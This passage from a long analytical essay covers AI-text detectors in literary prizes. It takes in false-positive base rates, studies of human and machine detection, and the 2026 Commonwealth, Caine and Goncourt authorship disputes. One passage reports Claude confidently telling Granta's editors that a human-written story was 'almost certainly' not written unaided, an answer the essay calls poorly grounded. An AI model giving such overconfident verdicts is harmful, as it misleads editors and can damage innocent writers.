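| 1% | 74 | 445 | 83% |
| 5% | 371 | 742 | 50% |

If 5 per cent of stories are machine-written and a detector is right about 95 per cent of both kinds of story, half the stories an organiser disqualified for being flagged would be human-written. There are 19 human stories for every machine-written one, so the 5 per cent of human stories wrongly flagged would equal in number the 95 per cent of machine-written stories correctly flagged.

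The result also depends on how common AI use is. If machines wrote 1 per cent of entries, a detector with a 1 per cent false-positive rate would be wrong about slightly more than half of the stories it flagged. The catch rate matters less. If the detector in the first row of the table caught only half of the machine-written stories, about 96 per cent of its flags would still be correct.

Readers often confuse a detector's false-positive rate with the chance that a person wrote a flagged story. In *Scanning for Pangram errors*, the blogger veryfineprint takes Pangram's claimed rate of one in 10,000 to mean that a flagged text has only a one in 10,000 chance of being written by a person. With the assumptions above, the chance would be about one in 500, which is still small but 20 times the blogger's figure.

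Testing only the winner produces far fewer false alarms than testing every entry, but it does not make a flag on the winning story more reliable. If winners are as likely as other entrants to have used AI, the last column of the table applies to them unchanged. Nobody knows whether they are. AI use would be more or less common among winners depending on whether the jury liked or disliked machine prose.

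People also tend to test a winner because its style has already made them suspicious. If the phrases that bothered them also raise the detector's score, the flag adds little new evidence. And readers who check the winners of hundreds of prizes will eventually get a false positive. At a false positive rate of 0.1 per cent, they could expect one for every 1,000 human-written winners, and the news would report that case.

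Odds offer a way to weigh a writer's working records against a detector's flag. Suppose the odds that a machine wrote a story are 1 to 19 before the test. If the detector catches 95 per cent of machine-written stories and wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of human ones, a flag multiplies those odds by 950 (95 divided by 0.1), making them 50 to 1. If the writer then produces dated drafts that a real author would be 50 times more likely to have than a cheat, the odds fall to even. Nobody can measure the strength of a set of drafts so exactly, but good records can outweigh a strong score.

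Emi and Spero themselves discourage people from using Pangram as the "sole arbiter" in plagiarism cases. NPR reports that the Authors Guild gives the same warning about accusing writers.

### Unusual styles

A detector with a low average false-positive rate can still have a high rate for a few writers. If it never wrongly flags 199 writers out of 200 but wrongly flags a fifth of the remaining writer's own stories, its average rate is 0.1 per cent. Under the assumptions above, a flagged story from that writer would have only a 20 per cent chance of being machine-written, compared with 98 per cent for the average entrant.

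*The uneven rise* provides some evidence that rates vary in this way. The researchers set an openly available Pangram model to flag 1 per cent of human texts, but it flagged 4.5 per cent of older English-only web pages and 28.5 per cent of bilingual ones. Pangram's commercial detector, which critics use, did far better on the same kind of material, so these figures don't apply to it. They do show that a rate measured on one collection can be badly wrong for another.

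Human editing can also change a detector's score. *Style as a Confound* (Park, Jeong and Kim, 2026) compared 135,389 academic manuscripts by non-native speakers with the versions that professional editors had corrected. False-positive rates across 13 detectors ranged from zero to 100 per cent, and the same edits raised scores on some detectors and lowered them on others. A publisher's copy editor could therefore affect how a detector labels a novel without using any AI.

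Other groups have been studied less. *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing* mentions anecdotal evidence that both people and detectors mistake some autistic writers' style for AI. *BAID* (Basu, Zhang and Raheja, 2025) tested four open-source detectors on more than 200,000 texts sorted by dialect, age, topic and other features. The detectors' results differed between groups mainly in how much AI-generated text they missed, rather than in how often they mistook human writing for AI.

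None of these figures is a false-positive rate for fiction in African, Caribbean or Indian English, which is what the Commonwealth and Caine organisers most needed. The closest evidence is The Atlantic's statement to NPR that Pangram had labelled the work of all 25 earlier Caine winners as entirely human. This is useful evidence against the idea that the detector simply reacts to African English. But 25 correct results are compatible with a false-positive rate of up to about 14 per cent, and some of the older stories may have been in the detector's training data.

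Pangram also ran the Commonwealth prize's regional winners since 2012 through its own program. Jenna Russell, a doctoral student who also works for Pangram, ran them for The Atlantic, according to Longreads (2026). An outside researcher with access to unpublished stories from before 2022 could run a more convincing test.

When a writer is accused, the best comparison is their own earlier work. If a detector flags stories that they demonstrably finished before 2022, their style is causing the flags. If it labels all those stories human and only the new one AI, the defence that their style triggered the flag is weaker, although people's writing does change. New writers, whom many of these prizes exist to find, may have little earlier work to test.

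### Readers as detectors

Some people are very good at recognising AI-generated text. Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks are accurate and robust detectors*, collected 150 articles from publications such as the New York Times and had LLMs write 150 more under the same headlines. Five people who often used LLMs for writing or editing judged all 300, with no training for the task and no feedback. Their majority vote was wrong about one article, which was machine-written.

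Four other people, who rarely used LLMs or never used them for writing, judged only the first 60 articles. They recognised 57 per cent of the generated articles and wrongly flagged about half of the human ones, which is close to chance, yet they rated their confidence at about 4 out of 5. They tended to treat unusual words and a neutral tone as signs of AI, whereas the experienced users knew which words and sentence patterns chatbots overuse.

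The five experts were not typical of frequent users, since the researchers tested ten experienced people to find four of them. Even so, one expert wrongly flagged nine of the 30 human articles in one batch, and another missed 25 of the 30 generated articles in a different batch. For a prize organiser, consulting one experienced reader is therefore much less reliable than taking a vote among five.

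The main study used no fiction. In a small pilot with amateur stories from Reddit, the inexperienced readers recognised 62.5 per cent of the generated stories, partly because the human ones contained slang and capital letters that the generated ones lacked. Edited human fiction would be harder to tell from generated fiction by these signs.

The 2023 Jiangsu science fiction competition, in eastern China, tested its judges in a similar way without telling them, by admitting Shen Yang's AI-generated story *The Land of Machine Memories*. Only one of the six realised that a machine had written it. Three voted for it, enough under the rules for a second prize, according to China Daily's *Possible indicator of things to come as science fiction award won by* (2024). Locus' *AI-Generated Novel Wins Chinese Competition* (2024) notes that the rules did not ban AI.

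Shen spent about three hours on the story, cutting a draft of 43,061 words to 5,915. The novelist Wang Yanzhong, one of the judges, had not suspected AI and thought the story outstanding compared with the work of beginners. Another novelist on the jury, Suo Hefu, found it disjointed and weak as literature. He still gave it 72 points, while giving some of the human entries 27.

The contest was mainly for beginners aged 14 to 45, so Suo's marks compare the program with amateurs. The result also does not show how well the judges could have detected AI if they had been looking for it. One out of six is low, but nobody recorded whether the judges would also have suspected some of the human stories, so their accuracy is unknown.

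### What readers prefer, and what a label does

Failing to recognise machine writing would matter less if juries reliably preferred human writing. Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025), in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books over Expert Human*, tested readers' preferences using passages of up to 450 words in the style of 50 acclaimed authors, including Han Kang and Salman Rushdie. Writers with a Master of Fine Arts (MFA), the usual American degree in creative writing, wrote some of the passages, and three LLMs wrote the rest. The 28 readers with MFA training and 516 college-educated general readers compared a human passage with an AI one, without labels, and chose which was better written and which was closer to the author's style.

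When the LLMs worked from instructions and a few examples, the MFA readers strongly preferred the human passages. Their odds of choosing the machine's passage as better written were about one-eighth of their odds of choosing the human one. General readers leaned towards the machine's passage on quality, choosing it in 50 to 62 per cent of comparisons, depending on the LLM.

The researchers then trained ChatGPT further on the complete works of 30 of the authors. After this, both groups preferred its passages. The researchers estimated that MFA readers would choose ChatGPT's passage as better written 58 per cent of the time and general readers 70 per cent. For closeness to the author's style, the figures were 74 and 80 per cent.

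This finding weakens the case for relying on expert jurors' taste alone to filter out AI writing, and the LLMs in the study are now well out of date. But imitating a known author for a page is a narrower task than writing a good story. A prize jury judges plot, structure and originality over thousands of words, and it usually wants a new voice. The MFA readers had also written the human passages, although none judged their own. Their preferences were fairly consistent with one another, while the general readers hardly agreed about quality.

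Readers tend to rate creative writing lower when they know, or think they know, that a machine was involved. *The Artificial Intelligence Disclosure Penalty* reports 16 experiments that Manav Raj, Justin Berg and Rob Seamans ran between March 2023 and June 2024 with 27,491 participants. Participants rated writing produced by ChatGPT, but only some were told that AI was involved. Disclosure lowered ratings of identical text by an average of 6.2 per cent, according to Michigan Ross' *Readers Less Favorable Toward AI-Generated Creative Writing, Berg Research Finds*. The drop persisted when the researchers changed the story's perspective, gave the AI human qualities or described the work as a collaboration. Participants saw the labelled writing as less authentic.

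For a prize with a disclosure rule, a 6 per cent penalty could easily separate a winner from a runner-up. Entrants who disclose a small use of AI may be penalised about as much as those who disclose a large one, since calling the work a collaboration did not reliably help. But the participants were not jurors, and their opinions did not always affect their behaviour. Abel gave 654 people a story labelled as written by either a human or AI. Those who saw the AI label rated the story lower, but they spent as long reading it and would have paid as much to finish it.

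*The human-authorship halo* (2025) reports that people favoured text labelled as human-written by 13.7 percentage points, while AI models favoured it by 34.3. Organisers who use an LLM to screen entries should therefore expect a larger bias from such labels than from human readers.

An organiser can reduce the effect of AI disclosures on judging by having jurors score the entries before they see any disclosure. The jurors could then read the notes on AI use and revise their scores, and the organiser could see how much the scores changed.

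## The Commonwealth and Caine prizes, 2026: two winners accused and cleared

In 2026, critics accused the winners of two short-story prizes of using generative AI. They based the accusations on detector scores and their own reading of the stories. Jamir Nazir, from Trinidad, had won the Caribbean round of the Commonwealth Short Story Prize, and Simbarashe Steyn Kundizeza, from Zimbabwe, had won the Caine Prize for African Writing. Both said they had written their stories themselves. The organisers of each prize spent about a month examining how their winner had worked, then cleared the writer and let the award stand.

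### Jamir Nazir and "The Serpent in the Grove"

The Commonwealth Foundation, an intergovernmental body, gives its prize to unpublished stories. Entry is free, and the judges do not know who wrote each story. They choose a winner for each of five regions, then an overall winner from those five. The 2020 winner for Africa writes in Literary Hub's *Everyone is an AI Cop Now* that a team of professional readers first cuts more than 7,000 entries to about 200.

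The literary magazine Granta had published the regional winners since the prize began in 2012. It did so for the last time on 12 May 2026, according to *Write Me a Commonwealth Story* (Kejera, 2026). Nazir's story is about a Trinidadian man who desires another woman, tries to kill his wife and fails. The judges had praised its "precise yet richly evocative" language.

Within a week, readers on social media pointed to features of the prose that they associated with AI and posted detector results. Literary Hub's *A prize-winning story published in Granta was (very likely) written by AI* called the evidence strong. Kejera reports that Pangram checked all the winning stories since 2012 and flagged at least some AI use in Nazir's and two others. *The burden of human authorship in the age of ChatGPT* notes that critics also accused two of the other four regional winners, whom the Foundation later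 cleared as well.

When Granta's editors asked Claude about the story, its response described the text as "almost certainly not produced unaided by a human", according to Global Voices' *The serpent in the code* (2026). Sigrid Rausing, Granta's publisher, said the judges might have rewarded "AI plagiarism" but added that "we don't yet know, and perhaps we never will know". Her uncertainty was more justified than Claude's confident answer. Some LLMs recognise machine prose well in controlled tests, but those tests use a fixed question and thousands of texts of known origin. An editor asking about one suspicious story has no comparable error rate, and the wording of the question may affect the answer.

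Nazir maintained that the story was his own. By 22 June Granta had ended its partnership with the prize, so future winners will lose their place in a well-known magazine.

### The Foundation's review

The rule at the time required entrants to confirm that the story was their own original work. Razmi Farook, the Foundation's director-general, relied on this promise in a statement of 19 May, *2026 Commonwealth Short Story Prize* (Farook, 2026). All the shortlisted writers had also told the Foundation that they had not used AI, which Farook said it had confirmed "upon further consultation". Farook wrote that the prize had to "operate on the principle of trust" until there was a reliable way to detect AI.

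The Foundation did not run entries through AI detectors because uploading unpublished work would raise questions of consent and ownership. This is a good reason not to scan 7,806 manuscripts whose authors never agreed to it. It is a weaker reason for the five regional winners, whose stories Granta had published and outsiders were already scanning, though it would still have applied to the winners' unpublished drafts.

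The Foundation then reviewed all five winning stories. According to *2026 Commonwealth Short Story Prize Update* (Farook, 2026), staff talked in detail with the writers about how they had worked, examined drafts, time-stamped documents and notes, and consulted the judges. The material also included outlines, according to the Daily Star, a Bangladeshi newspaper quoted in Repeating Islands' *Jamir Nazir wins 2026 Commonwealth Short Story Prize following AI review* (2026). On 22 June, Farook announced that the Foundation was "satisfied that AI was not used to write the winning stories".

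The Foundation named Nazir the overall winner on 30 June, and Scroll.in reported it the same day in *Jamir Nazir wins 2026 Commonwealth Short Story Prize* (2026). Louise Doughty, who chaired the judges, called the story original, poetic and deeply moving.

Farook also pointed out that at least seven people had read each winning story. That is good evidence that the stories impressed experienced readers, but it is little evidence of where the prose came from unless those readers also knew LLM writing well. The main weakness was that the Foundation had publicly vouched for its writers a month before it finished the review. Critics would have found Nazir's clearance harder to dismiss if it had come from an outside reviewer.

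The Foundation has not yet replaced the rule. It has postponed the opening of the 2027 prize to January to review its procedures, entry rules and guidelines, according to the Commonwealth Foundation's *Commonwealth Short Story Prize* page. It has also begun talks with other organisations about when literary prizes should use AI detectors.

### Simbarashe Steyn Kundizeza and "The Blue Fighter"

The £10,000 Caine Prize goes to a published short story by an African writer, entered by its publisher. Kundizeza won on 6 October (Brittle Paper, *Simbarashe Steyn Kundizeza on Weathering the AI Controversy*, 2026) with a story that The Shallow Tales Review had published in 2025. In it, a Zimbabwean father quits his job and spends the family's shrinking money on exotic fish during hyperinflation.

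On Sunday 11 October The Atlantic published an article by the journalist Vauhini Vara, *Yet Another Literary Prizewinner Seems to Be AI*. The AI detector Pangram had labelled the whole story as AI-generated except for an excerpt from another author's poem, according to Mutsaka (2026), in *Caine Prize clears Zimbabwean author of AI writing allegations*. This is slight evidence in Pangram's favour, since it labelled as human the one passage certain to be someone else's. But the passage was verse, so Pangram may only have responded to the change from prose.

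Vara also relied on her own reading, according to the BBC's *Zimbabwean author denies using AI to write award-winning story* (2026). She noticed many metaphors and many sentences that reject one description and then offer another, such as a mother reacting "Not with anger, but with the quiet resignation" of someone who had expected the moment. She thinks both are common in AI-generated text. She also found a story that Kundizeza published in 2021, which Pangram labelled entirely human. She liked it, and thought it so different in tone that another person might have written it.

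She thought much less of the winning story, calling it "maudlin and full of tired tropes" (quoted in allAfrica, *It's My Work, I Stand By It*, 2026). This should not count as evidence of AI use, because people have always written sentimental stories and juries have sometimes given them prizes.

Kundizeza replied on X two days after the article appeared: "For the avoidance of doubt, I wrote The Blue Fighter." He said he had documented the story's development and that it had gone through the usual editing. He had heard the South African poet Vangile Gantsho read a poem in Ghana about her father's obsession with building fish tanks, and he combined it with memories of his own family around 2002. His father, an accountant, had given up his job to grow tomatoes. About his earlier story, he said that writers do not work from "a single fixed template" and may improve a lot in five years, as ABC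 News' *Zimbabwe’s Caine Prize winner rejects claim he used AI* (2026) reports.

He is right that a change of style is weak evidence. The 2021 story makes it less likely that his ordinary writing sets off the detector, but it is only one story, and he wrote it about four years before "The Blue Fighter".

Ellah Wakatama, who chairs the prize's trustees, said the magazine had contacted her on the Friday and published on the Sunday. She told the BBC she wished it had looked for evidence from "real human investigation" to set beside Pangram's result. She also wrongly described Pangram as "not yet tested". Several research groups have tested it, though nobody has published a test on a large collection of recent African fiction.

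The Atlantic defended the article in a statement to NPR, arguing that when one of the most accurate detectors labels a winning story as almost entirely AI-generated, and the work of all 25 earlier winners as human, it is "in the public interest to raise the possibility" that the result is correct. The human labels for earlier winners make the new result more striking. The prize had not checked any entries for AI, so without outside scrutiny the question might never have come up.

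But the magazine could have raised the possibility more cautiously. Its headline and its verdict on the story's quality suggested that the matter was nearly settled, though Kundizeza had drafts that might have answered the accusation. The Caine organisers took a month to examine them, and a magazine may reasonably decline to wait that long. With a few more days, however, it could have reported that he had records and was willing to show them.

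### The Caine organisers' findings

The Caine Prize opened its review on the day the article appeared. Caine Prize's *Press* page gives the organisers' account of it. Susi Owusu, the interim director, led the work. She and her colleagues interviewed Kundizeza, the judges and The Shallow Tales Review, and an independent digital forensic investigator analysed the metadata of the drafts. On 11 November the trustees announced these findings:

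- Kundizeza had created four Word documents as drafts before he submitted the final version, with up to 27 hours of writing and editing.
- He and the publisher had supplied documents that showed how the story developed.
- He began with the idea in April 2025 and finished in June 2025, after much communication with the poet who had inspired the story.
- The organisers found no evidence that he had used generative AI to produce it.
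- They regarded AI detectors alone as an unreliable basis for deciding who wrote a text.

The trustees confirmed the award and called the matter closed. Kundizeza told NPR that the outcome was "a huge relief and small measure of vindication", though he expected some people to keep believing the detector.

The two prizes used similar procedures, but the Caine review went further in collecting evidence from people other than the writer.

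| | Commonwealth Short Story Prize | Caine Prize |
|---|---|---|
| Stories reviewed | Five regional winners | One winner |
| Time taken | About a month, ending on 22 June | 11 October to 11 November |
| People consulted | The writers and the judges | The writer, the judges and the story's first publisher |
| Records | Drafts, time-stamped documents, notes and outlines | Four Word drafts and documents from the writer and publisher |
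| Outside specialist | None announced | A digital forensic investigator |
| Conclusion | Satisfied that AI was not used to write the stories | No evidence that the writer had used AI to produce the story |

The Caine organisers worded their conclusion more cautiously, but this doesn't mean they had more doubt. An investigation can find evidence of AI use, but if it finds none, hardly any writer could prove that they never used it.

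### What drafts, metadata and interviews can prove

An interviewer can ask why the story opens where it does, which scenes the writer cut and what an editor changed. Someone who had only pasted in generated text would struggle to answer. But a writer who had worked closely on a generated draft might answer well, and a shy or forgetful author might answer badly about a story that was entirely their own. Interviews are therefore most useful when the answers can be compared with documents, for example when the writer remembers deleting a scene and an early draft contains it.

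The judges have no first-hand knowledge of how the author wrote a story, and they have an interest in having chosen well. The Shallow Tales Review's editors were better witnesses because they could say what Kundizeza had sent them, when it arrived and how it changed during editing, though they could not see what happened before that.

His communication with the poet supports his account of where the idea came from. A story that began in a conversation about a particular poem is easier to trace than one whose author can only say that the idea occurred to them. But the communication cannot show who wrote the sentences, since a writer can have a chatbot write up their own idea.

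Metadata gives more exact information. A modern Word file is a compressed folder of smaller files, some of which record:

- when the document was created and last saved, and under which user name;
- how many times it has been saved;
- the total editing time, roughly the number of minutes that the document has been open on screen;
- code numbers that Word attaches to pieces of text, and that change from one save to the next.

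A page that a writer drafts over several evenings usually contains many different code numbers, while a page pasted in all at once usually has only one. But a writer who copies a finished story into Word from another program or a handwritten draft also leaves a single code, as do some ways of converting a file. The Caine organisers did not explain which of these records their investigator used.

The 27 hours were probably a count of this kind, which would explain the words "up to", since Word also counts time when the document is open and the writer is thinking or away from the desk. The figure is plausible for a short story. Caine Prize entries must now be 3,000 to 10,000 words long, so 27 hours would mean about 110 to 370 finished words an hour. Shen Yang, by contrast, spent about three hours producing *The Land of Machine Memories* with AI. Long hours over several drafts are therefore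 more likely from someone writing a story than from someone generating one, though they don't rule out someone typing out or reworking generated passages.

The dates on his drafts are Kundizeza's strongest evidence. He finished the story in June 2025, and entries for the 2026 prize opened on 1 December 2025, according to the Caine Prize's *How to Enter*. The accusation came in October 2026. Unless somebody altered the dates, the drafts existed long before anyone had a reason to prepare a defence.

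The dates in a Word file can be altered, because Word takes them from the computer's clock and free programs can rewrite them. An investigator can look for contradictions, such as a last-saved date earlier than the release of the version of Word that saved the file. Copies held by other people are harder to fake. If a writer emailed a draft to an editor in May, the editor's mail server has its own record of when it arrived. The Caine organisers had documents from the publisher as well as the author, which makes a false chronology much less likely.

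These records show how a text developed on the page, but they can't show whether the writer thought of a sentence or got it from a chatbot in another window. The same is true of any writer's drafts, so this is no reason to doubt Nazir or Kundizeza in particular. The records are still useful evidence, because drafts that change over weeks in the way the author describes are much more likely if the author wrote the story.

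The evidence that Kundizeza used AI was a strong detector result, the fact that his earlier story and the previous winners were labelled human, and Vara's reading of the style. The evidence against it was his own account, dated drafts, a publisher's records, his communication with a poet and an outside specialist's analysis. The organisers were right to give the evidence against it more weight, because it concerns what he did, while the detector result concerns only the wording. Nobody has publicly challenged the authenticity of the records.

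Other readers can't check that weighing, since the organisers published only a summary. The organisers could have named the investigator and described the method while keeping the drafts private. With Kundizeza's agreement, they could also have run the four drafts and several of his older stories through the detector to see when the flagged passages first appeared. This might have explained the result, or at least shown how seriously to take it.

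The F. Sionil Jose Young Writers Award, a Philippine short-story prize, asks all entrants for such records at the start, whether or not they are under suspicion. According to The Varsitarian's *2026 F. Sionil Jose Young Writers Award adopts AI verification policy* (2026), they must submit drafts, revision histories, research notes or similar material, and the organisers may disqualify an entry that lacks satisfactory evidence of "predominantly human authorship". This moves the burden of proof from the accuser to the writer, and puts people who write by hand or throw away old drafts at a disadvantage. The policy became public on 13 July and entries closed on 15 August, too late for many entrants to start keeping records of a story they had already written.

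A prize with thousands of entries couldn't read everybody's drafts. It could tell entrants to keep them and then ask only the finalists.

### Who gets checked, and how readers hear African and Caribbean English

Many of the writers accused in 2026 are Black, and NPR described everyone accused in that year's prize scandals as nonwhite. They included Thélyson Orélien, whose novel the Goncourt jury dropped. Wakatama called the bias racism and told NPR that anybody who denied it was "just lying". The Zimbabwean novelist Joe Ruzvidzo spoke of "literary stop-and-frisk", after the American police practice of searching people in the street. Wale Lawal, the Nigerian founder of the magazine The Republic, called the Atlantic article racist and "wildly unethical". The complaints concern both whose work critics choose to check and how programs and readers treat the writing itself.

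Uneven scrutiny would matter even if detectors were equally accurate for everyone. Suppose two regions each have 1,000 prize-winners, and 5 per cent in each use AI. If critics check every winner's story from the first region with a detector that catches 95 per cent of AI use, they expose about 48 writers. If they check only 100 stories from the second, they expose about five. The public sees about ten times as many scandals in the first region, and writers there who didn't use AI are also ten times as likely to be falsely accused.

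Nobody has counted how often journalists and readers run the winners of different prizes through a detector, so the extent of any imbalance is unknown. The Atlantic checked earlier winners of the Caine Prize, and Pangram checked those of the Commonwealth Prize. These checks test whether the program treats African and other Commonwealth writers fairly, but they don't answer the complaint about selection. To answer that, someone would have to check recent winners of comparable American and British prizes in the same way and publish the results, whatever they were.

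Accusations also come from insiders. Global Voices reports that Kevin Jared Hosein, a Trinidadian novelist who won the Caribbean prize in 2015, was angry that the Foundation kept defending Nazir. The writers who lose to a machine-made story in a Commonwealth or African contest are mostly Commonwealth or African themselves. They have as much right to a fair competition as anyone else, and leaving these prizes unchecked would let them down.

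On the second complaint, Kejera argues that detectors are unreliable and biased against people who speak "non-standard" English. The study usually cited for this is from 2023 and did not test Pangram. Vara cited newer research from the Free University of Brussels, in which Pangram and two other detectors produced no false positives on English texts by non-native speakers. The researchers still recommended treating a flag only as a starting point for investigation.

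Neither study quite fits the writers in question. Many Caribbean authors are native speakers of English, and many African authors have used it since primary school. They may write with local idioms and rhythms, which is different from writing English as a foreign language.

The earlier prize-winners are a better test of Pangram. The Commonwealth prize has had about 75 regional winners since 2012, at five a year, and Pangram flagged three. A program that simply mistook Caribbean, African or Indian English for machine prose would have flagged many more. This makes a general bias unlikely, but Pangram could still be wrong about an individual style. People may also be picking up phrases from the AI-generated text they now read every day, and the older stories would not show that effect.

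Human readers may be less fair than the program. A commentator in Friday Things' *The Problem With the Latest AI Literary Scandal Isn’t Actually the AI* found that Nazir's critics often confused real signs of AI with phrases and ideas that were merely unfamiliar. Some people investigated whether the winning authors existed. That confusion fits the experiment by Russell and colleagues, in which people with little chatbot experience took unusual words as a sign of AI.

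Vara's two signs have a similar problem, because dense metaphor and balanced contrasts are common in literary prose and oratory, and a jury may reward them. Counting them in one story means little unless someone also counts them in comparable stories from before 2022. Vara used the detector on earlier winners, but the BBC's account mentions no such comparison for the stylistic features.

A false accusation also harms new writers more than established ones. A famous novelist can point to earlier books and has an agent and a publisher to help with a defence. Farook pointed out that many of the writers found through a free, anonymous contest are at the beginning of their careers and have never dealt with worldwide attention. Such a writer may have only a few old drafts on one laptop to show as evidence, and the accusation may be the first thing most readers learn about them.

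### The Caine Prize's rules for 2027

Entries for the 2026 Caine Prize depended on the writers' word that their work was original. For 2027 the organisers have adopted a ban together with declarations. According to Caine Prize's *Enter the Prize*, the rules are as follows:

- AI-generated stories are ineligible.
- Stories that someone has translated with AI are also ineligible, although the prize accepts other translations.
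- The work must reflect "the writer's own thinking, creativity, voice and judgment" and comply with the prize's AI Use Policy.
- The publisher signs a declaration about AI and plagiarism when entering a story, and the author signs one on reaching the shortlist.

The organisers have also promised guidance for judges on raising concerns about AI, and a published procedure for dealing with future allegations.

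Entangled Text's *Caine Prize opens 2027 entries with an AI ban* (2026), a news item from a company that makes AI writing tools, reports that the policy also excludes AI-generated text that the writer has edited or rewritten, allows grammar and spelling tools, and requires the writer's consent before the organisers run a story through an AI detector.

The rule on edited text would exclude a story like *Erinnerung*, no matter how much its author had reworked the ChatGPT material. The exception for grammar tools allows ordinary corrections, but as with the Nebula rule, it is unclear whether it covers checkers built on LLMs. The words "own thinking" go further than the ban on generated prose and could rule out a plot that came from a chatbot, but the entry page doesn't mention ideas or research.

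Only the publisher and the author have to sign the declarations, even when a translated story wins and the translator receives 30 per cent of the money. An author who wrote in Shona or Arabic may not know whether the translator used AI. Asking the translator to sign too would be an easy improvement.

Like the Nebula ban, the policy applies to work finished before the announcement, since the 2027 prize covers stories published between 24 October 2023 and 24 October 2026.

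Requiring consent for a detector check answers the Commonwealth Foundation's main objection, at least for writers who agree. But consent means little if judges treat a refusal as a confession, and if refusing has no consequences, entrants who used AI will refuse. A fair rule might let writers who decline the check show drafts instead.

It also applies only to the prize's organisers. Every story entered has already been published, so a journalist or reader can copy it into a detector without asking anyone. The organisers could reduce the risk by asking all shortlisted writers for consent and drafts before announcing a winner, so that they could respond the day an accusation appeared.

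## The Prix Goncourt, 2026: a novel removed from the longlist

The Académie Goncourt, the literary society that awards France's most prestigious book prize, acted much faster than the Commonwealth and Caine organisers. On 25 September 2026, within days of an accusation on social media, it removed Thélyson Orélien's novel *C'était ça ou mourir* ("It Was That or Die") from its longlist, saying AI had in all likelihood produced most of it. Orélien says no sentence came from a machine. Almost four weeks later, his Quebec publisher announced that it had found traces of AI in the working files but did not know how much AI had contributed.

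### A first novel and an anonymous account

Orélien is a Canadian writer who left Haiti after the 2010 earthquake. His first novel follows a Haitian refugee, Jonas Dorléon, to Quebec, and he has said that it draws on his own experience. Les Éditions du Boréal published it in Quebec and Grasset in France. The book won the novel prize of Fnac, a French chain of book and electronics shops, and on 2 September the Académie put it on its first list of 16 books. The Goncourt pays only about ten euros, but winning can add hundreds of thousands of sales, according to *Thélyson Orélien Withdrawn from Prix Goncourt 2026 First Selection Over AI Controversy* (Murua, 2026).

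In mid-September an anonymous X account called "Balance ton Claude", after "Balance ton porc", the French counterpart of #MeToo, accused Orélien of using AI. MTL Blog's *Publisher cuts ties with Quebec author after saying it found evidence* (2026), a Canadian Press report, describes the allegation that the AI detector Pangram had found excerpts of the novel to be written "almost entirely" by AI. An accuser can choose which excerpts to publish, so this was weaker evidence about the novel than a score for all its pages would have been.

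Orélien told the newspaper Libération that he was "not sad, but angry". He said he was putting together a file with his two publishers to prove he had written the book, and he linked the attacks to racism he had faced since arriving in France. Boréal said it supported him, and Grasset condemned what it called denigrating attacks.

Boréal soon became more cautious, promising by 23 September to take the allegations "very seriously" (*Boréal assure prendre «très au sérieux» les allégations visant Thélyson Orélien*, 2026). It then suspended its promotion of the novel, citing concern for the author's well-being. Murua places the suspension after the Académie's decision, but Boursorama's *Thélyson Orélien sorti de la sélection du Goncourt* (2026), published on the day of the decision, reports that the suspension came first.

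Meanwhile, journalists found that some of Orélien's older writing resembled other people's books and news reports, with some paragraphs nearly identical. Nolin (2026), in *Thélyson Orélien répond enfin à la controverse entourant son roman*, credits the finding to an analysis by Décrypteurs, a team at the public broadcaster Radio-Canada. Entangled Text's *Quebec publisher keeps Thélyson Orélien novel on sale* (2026) identifies two of the texts with copied passages, a short story from 2012 and an opinion piece from 2013. Orélien later admitted plagiarism in his early work and apologised, but his admission did not extend to the novel.

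### Two grounds for removal

The Académie gave two reasons in its statement of 25 September, which Murua prints in English. One was the plagiarism, which had "just been revealed". The other was that "reliable researchers and journalists" had concluded in several analyses that the novel was "in all likelihood largely the product of Artificial Intelligence". The statement did not name the researchers or journalists. Pascal Bruckner, a novelist and essayist who belongs to the Académie, said publicly that he had opposed the decision.

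The plagiarism was well established, since anyone could compare the passages, but it had little to do with the book under consideration. The Goncourt goes to the best prose work of the year, and the copied passages were in texts more than ten years old. The Académie may reasonably decline to honour someone who has plagiarised, but that would be a judgement about the author, and it would have applied equally if nobody had mentioned AI.

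Past plagiarism is also evidence, but only weak evidence, that a writer might secretly use AI. If one novel in 20 is largely AI-generated, and a record of plagiarism triples the odds from 1:19 to 3:19, the probability rises from 5 per cent to about 14 per cent. The plagiarism alone therefore could not have justified the Académie's conclusion about AI, which had to depend almost entirely on the analyses.

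The president of the Académie, the novelist Philippe Claudel, defended the decision on 23 October in a radio interview, RTL's *Tout convergeait, quels que soient les détecteurs* (2026). He said that everything pointed the same way, whichever detector was used. Agreement between detectors makes a fault peculiar to one program unlikely, but it is weaker evidence than it would be if their errors were independent. If two detectors each wrongly flag one human-written novel in 1,000, and their errors are independent, both will wrongly flag the same novel once in a million. If the same unusual style misleads both, that could happen nearly once in 1,000. Detectors are trained on similar collections of human and machine prose, so the actual rate is probably between these two figures.

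The near-zero error rate that Desai and colleagues measured for Pangram may also not apply to Orélien's novel, because they tested English texts and he grew up in Haiti and wrote the novel in French. That is no reason to assume that the detectors were wrong about him. A novel gives them much more text than a short story does, which reduces random errors but not errors caused by the author's style. The best check would have been to run the same detectors on other recent French novels and on French fiction by Haitian writers from before 2022.

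### How sure is "in all likelihood"?

The phrase means something stronger than "more likely than not" and weaker than "certain". If it means about 90 per cent, and an organiser removed a book every time it was that sure, about one in ten of those removals would be mistaken. Whether that is acceptable depends on how much harm a mistaken removal does and who suffers it.

The Académie does not need as much proof as a court would, because no novelist has a right to a place on its list. Every year it passes over hundreds of good novels without giving reasons. Keeping a book that is probably machine-made also takes a place from another writer. On this reasoning, a 90 per cent probability is enough to leave a book out, and perhaps a much lower one would be too.

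But the Académie also announced its conclusion, which requires better evidence than removing the book. Removal takes away an author's chance of winning, but a public statement from the country's leading literary jury that a machine probably wrote his first novel may affect the rest of his career. The Académie didn't mention drafts in its statement, or say that anybody had questioned Orélien, who had already promised to document his work.

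The Académie could have waited until 6 October, eleven days later, when the list was due to shrink from 16 titles to eight, and dropped the novel then without comment, though everyone would have guessed why. It could also have suspended the book while Orélien assembled his file, since the finalists were not due until 27 October and the prize until early November.

The Académie had a good reason to act quickly, however. School pupils, prisoners and students abroad award their own versions of the Goncourt, and the Académie said it wanted to send them in particular a clear message. Pupils were starting to read the longlisted books that autumn, so a delay would have meant more of them reading and judging a novel the Académie no longer trusted.

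In its statement, the Académie cited no rule on AI that the novel had broken. It probably had none, since the statement would have been the natural place to cite one. It appealed instead to its role of promoting and honouring "literature written by men and women". That is a fair description of what most people have always taken the Goncourt to be for, and a novel largely written by a machine would fall outside it with or without a written rule. Smaller uses of AI raise a problem, because the Académie ended by refusing to endorse "the creation of texts generated with the help of AI", which covers much more than a novel that is "largely" a machine's.

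### Orélien's account of the book

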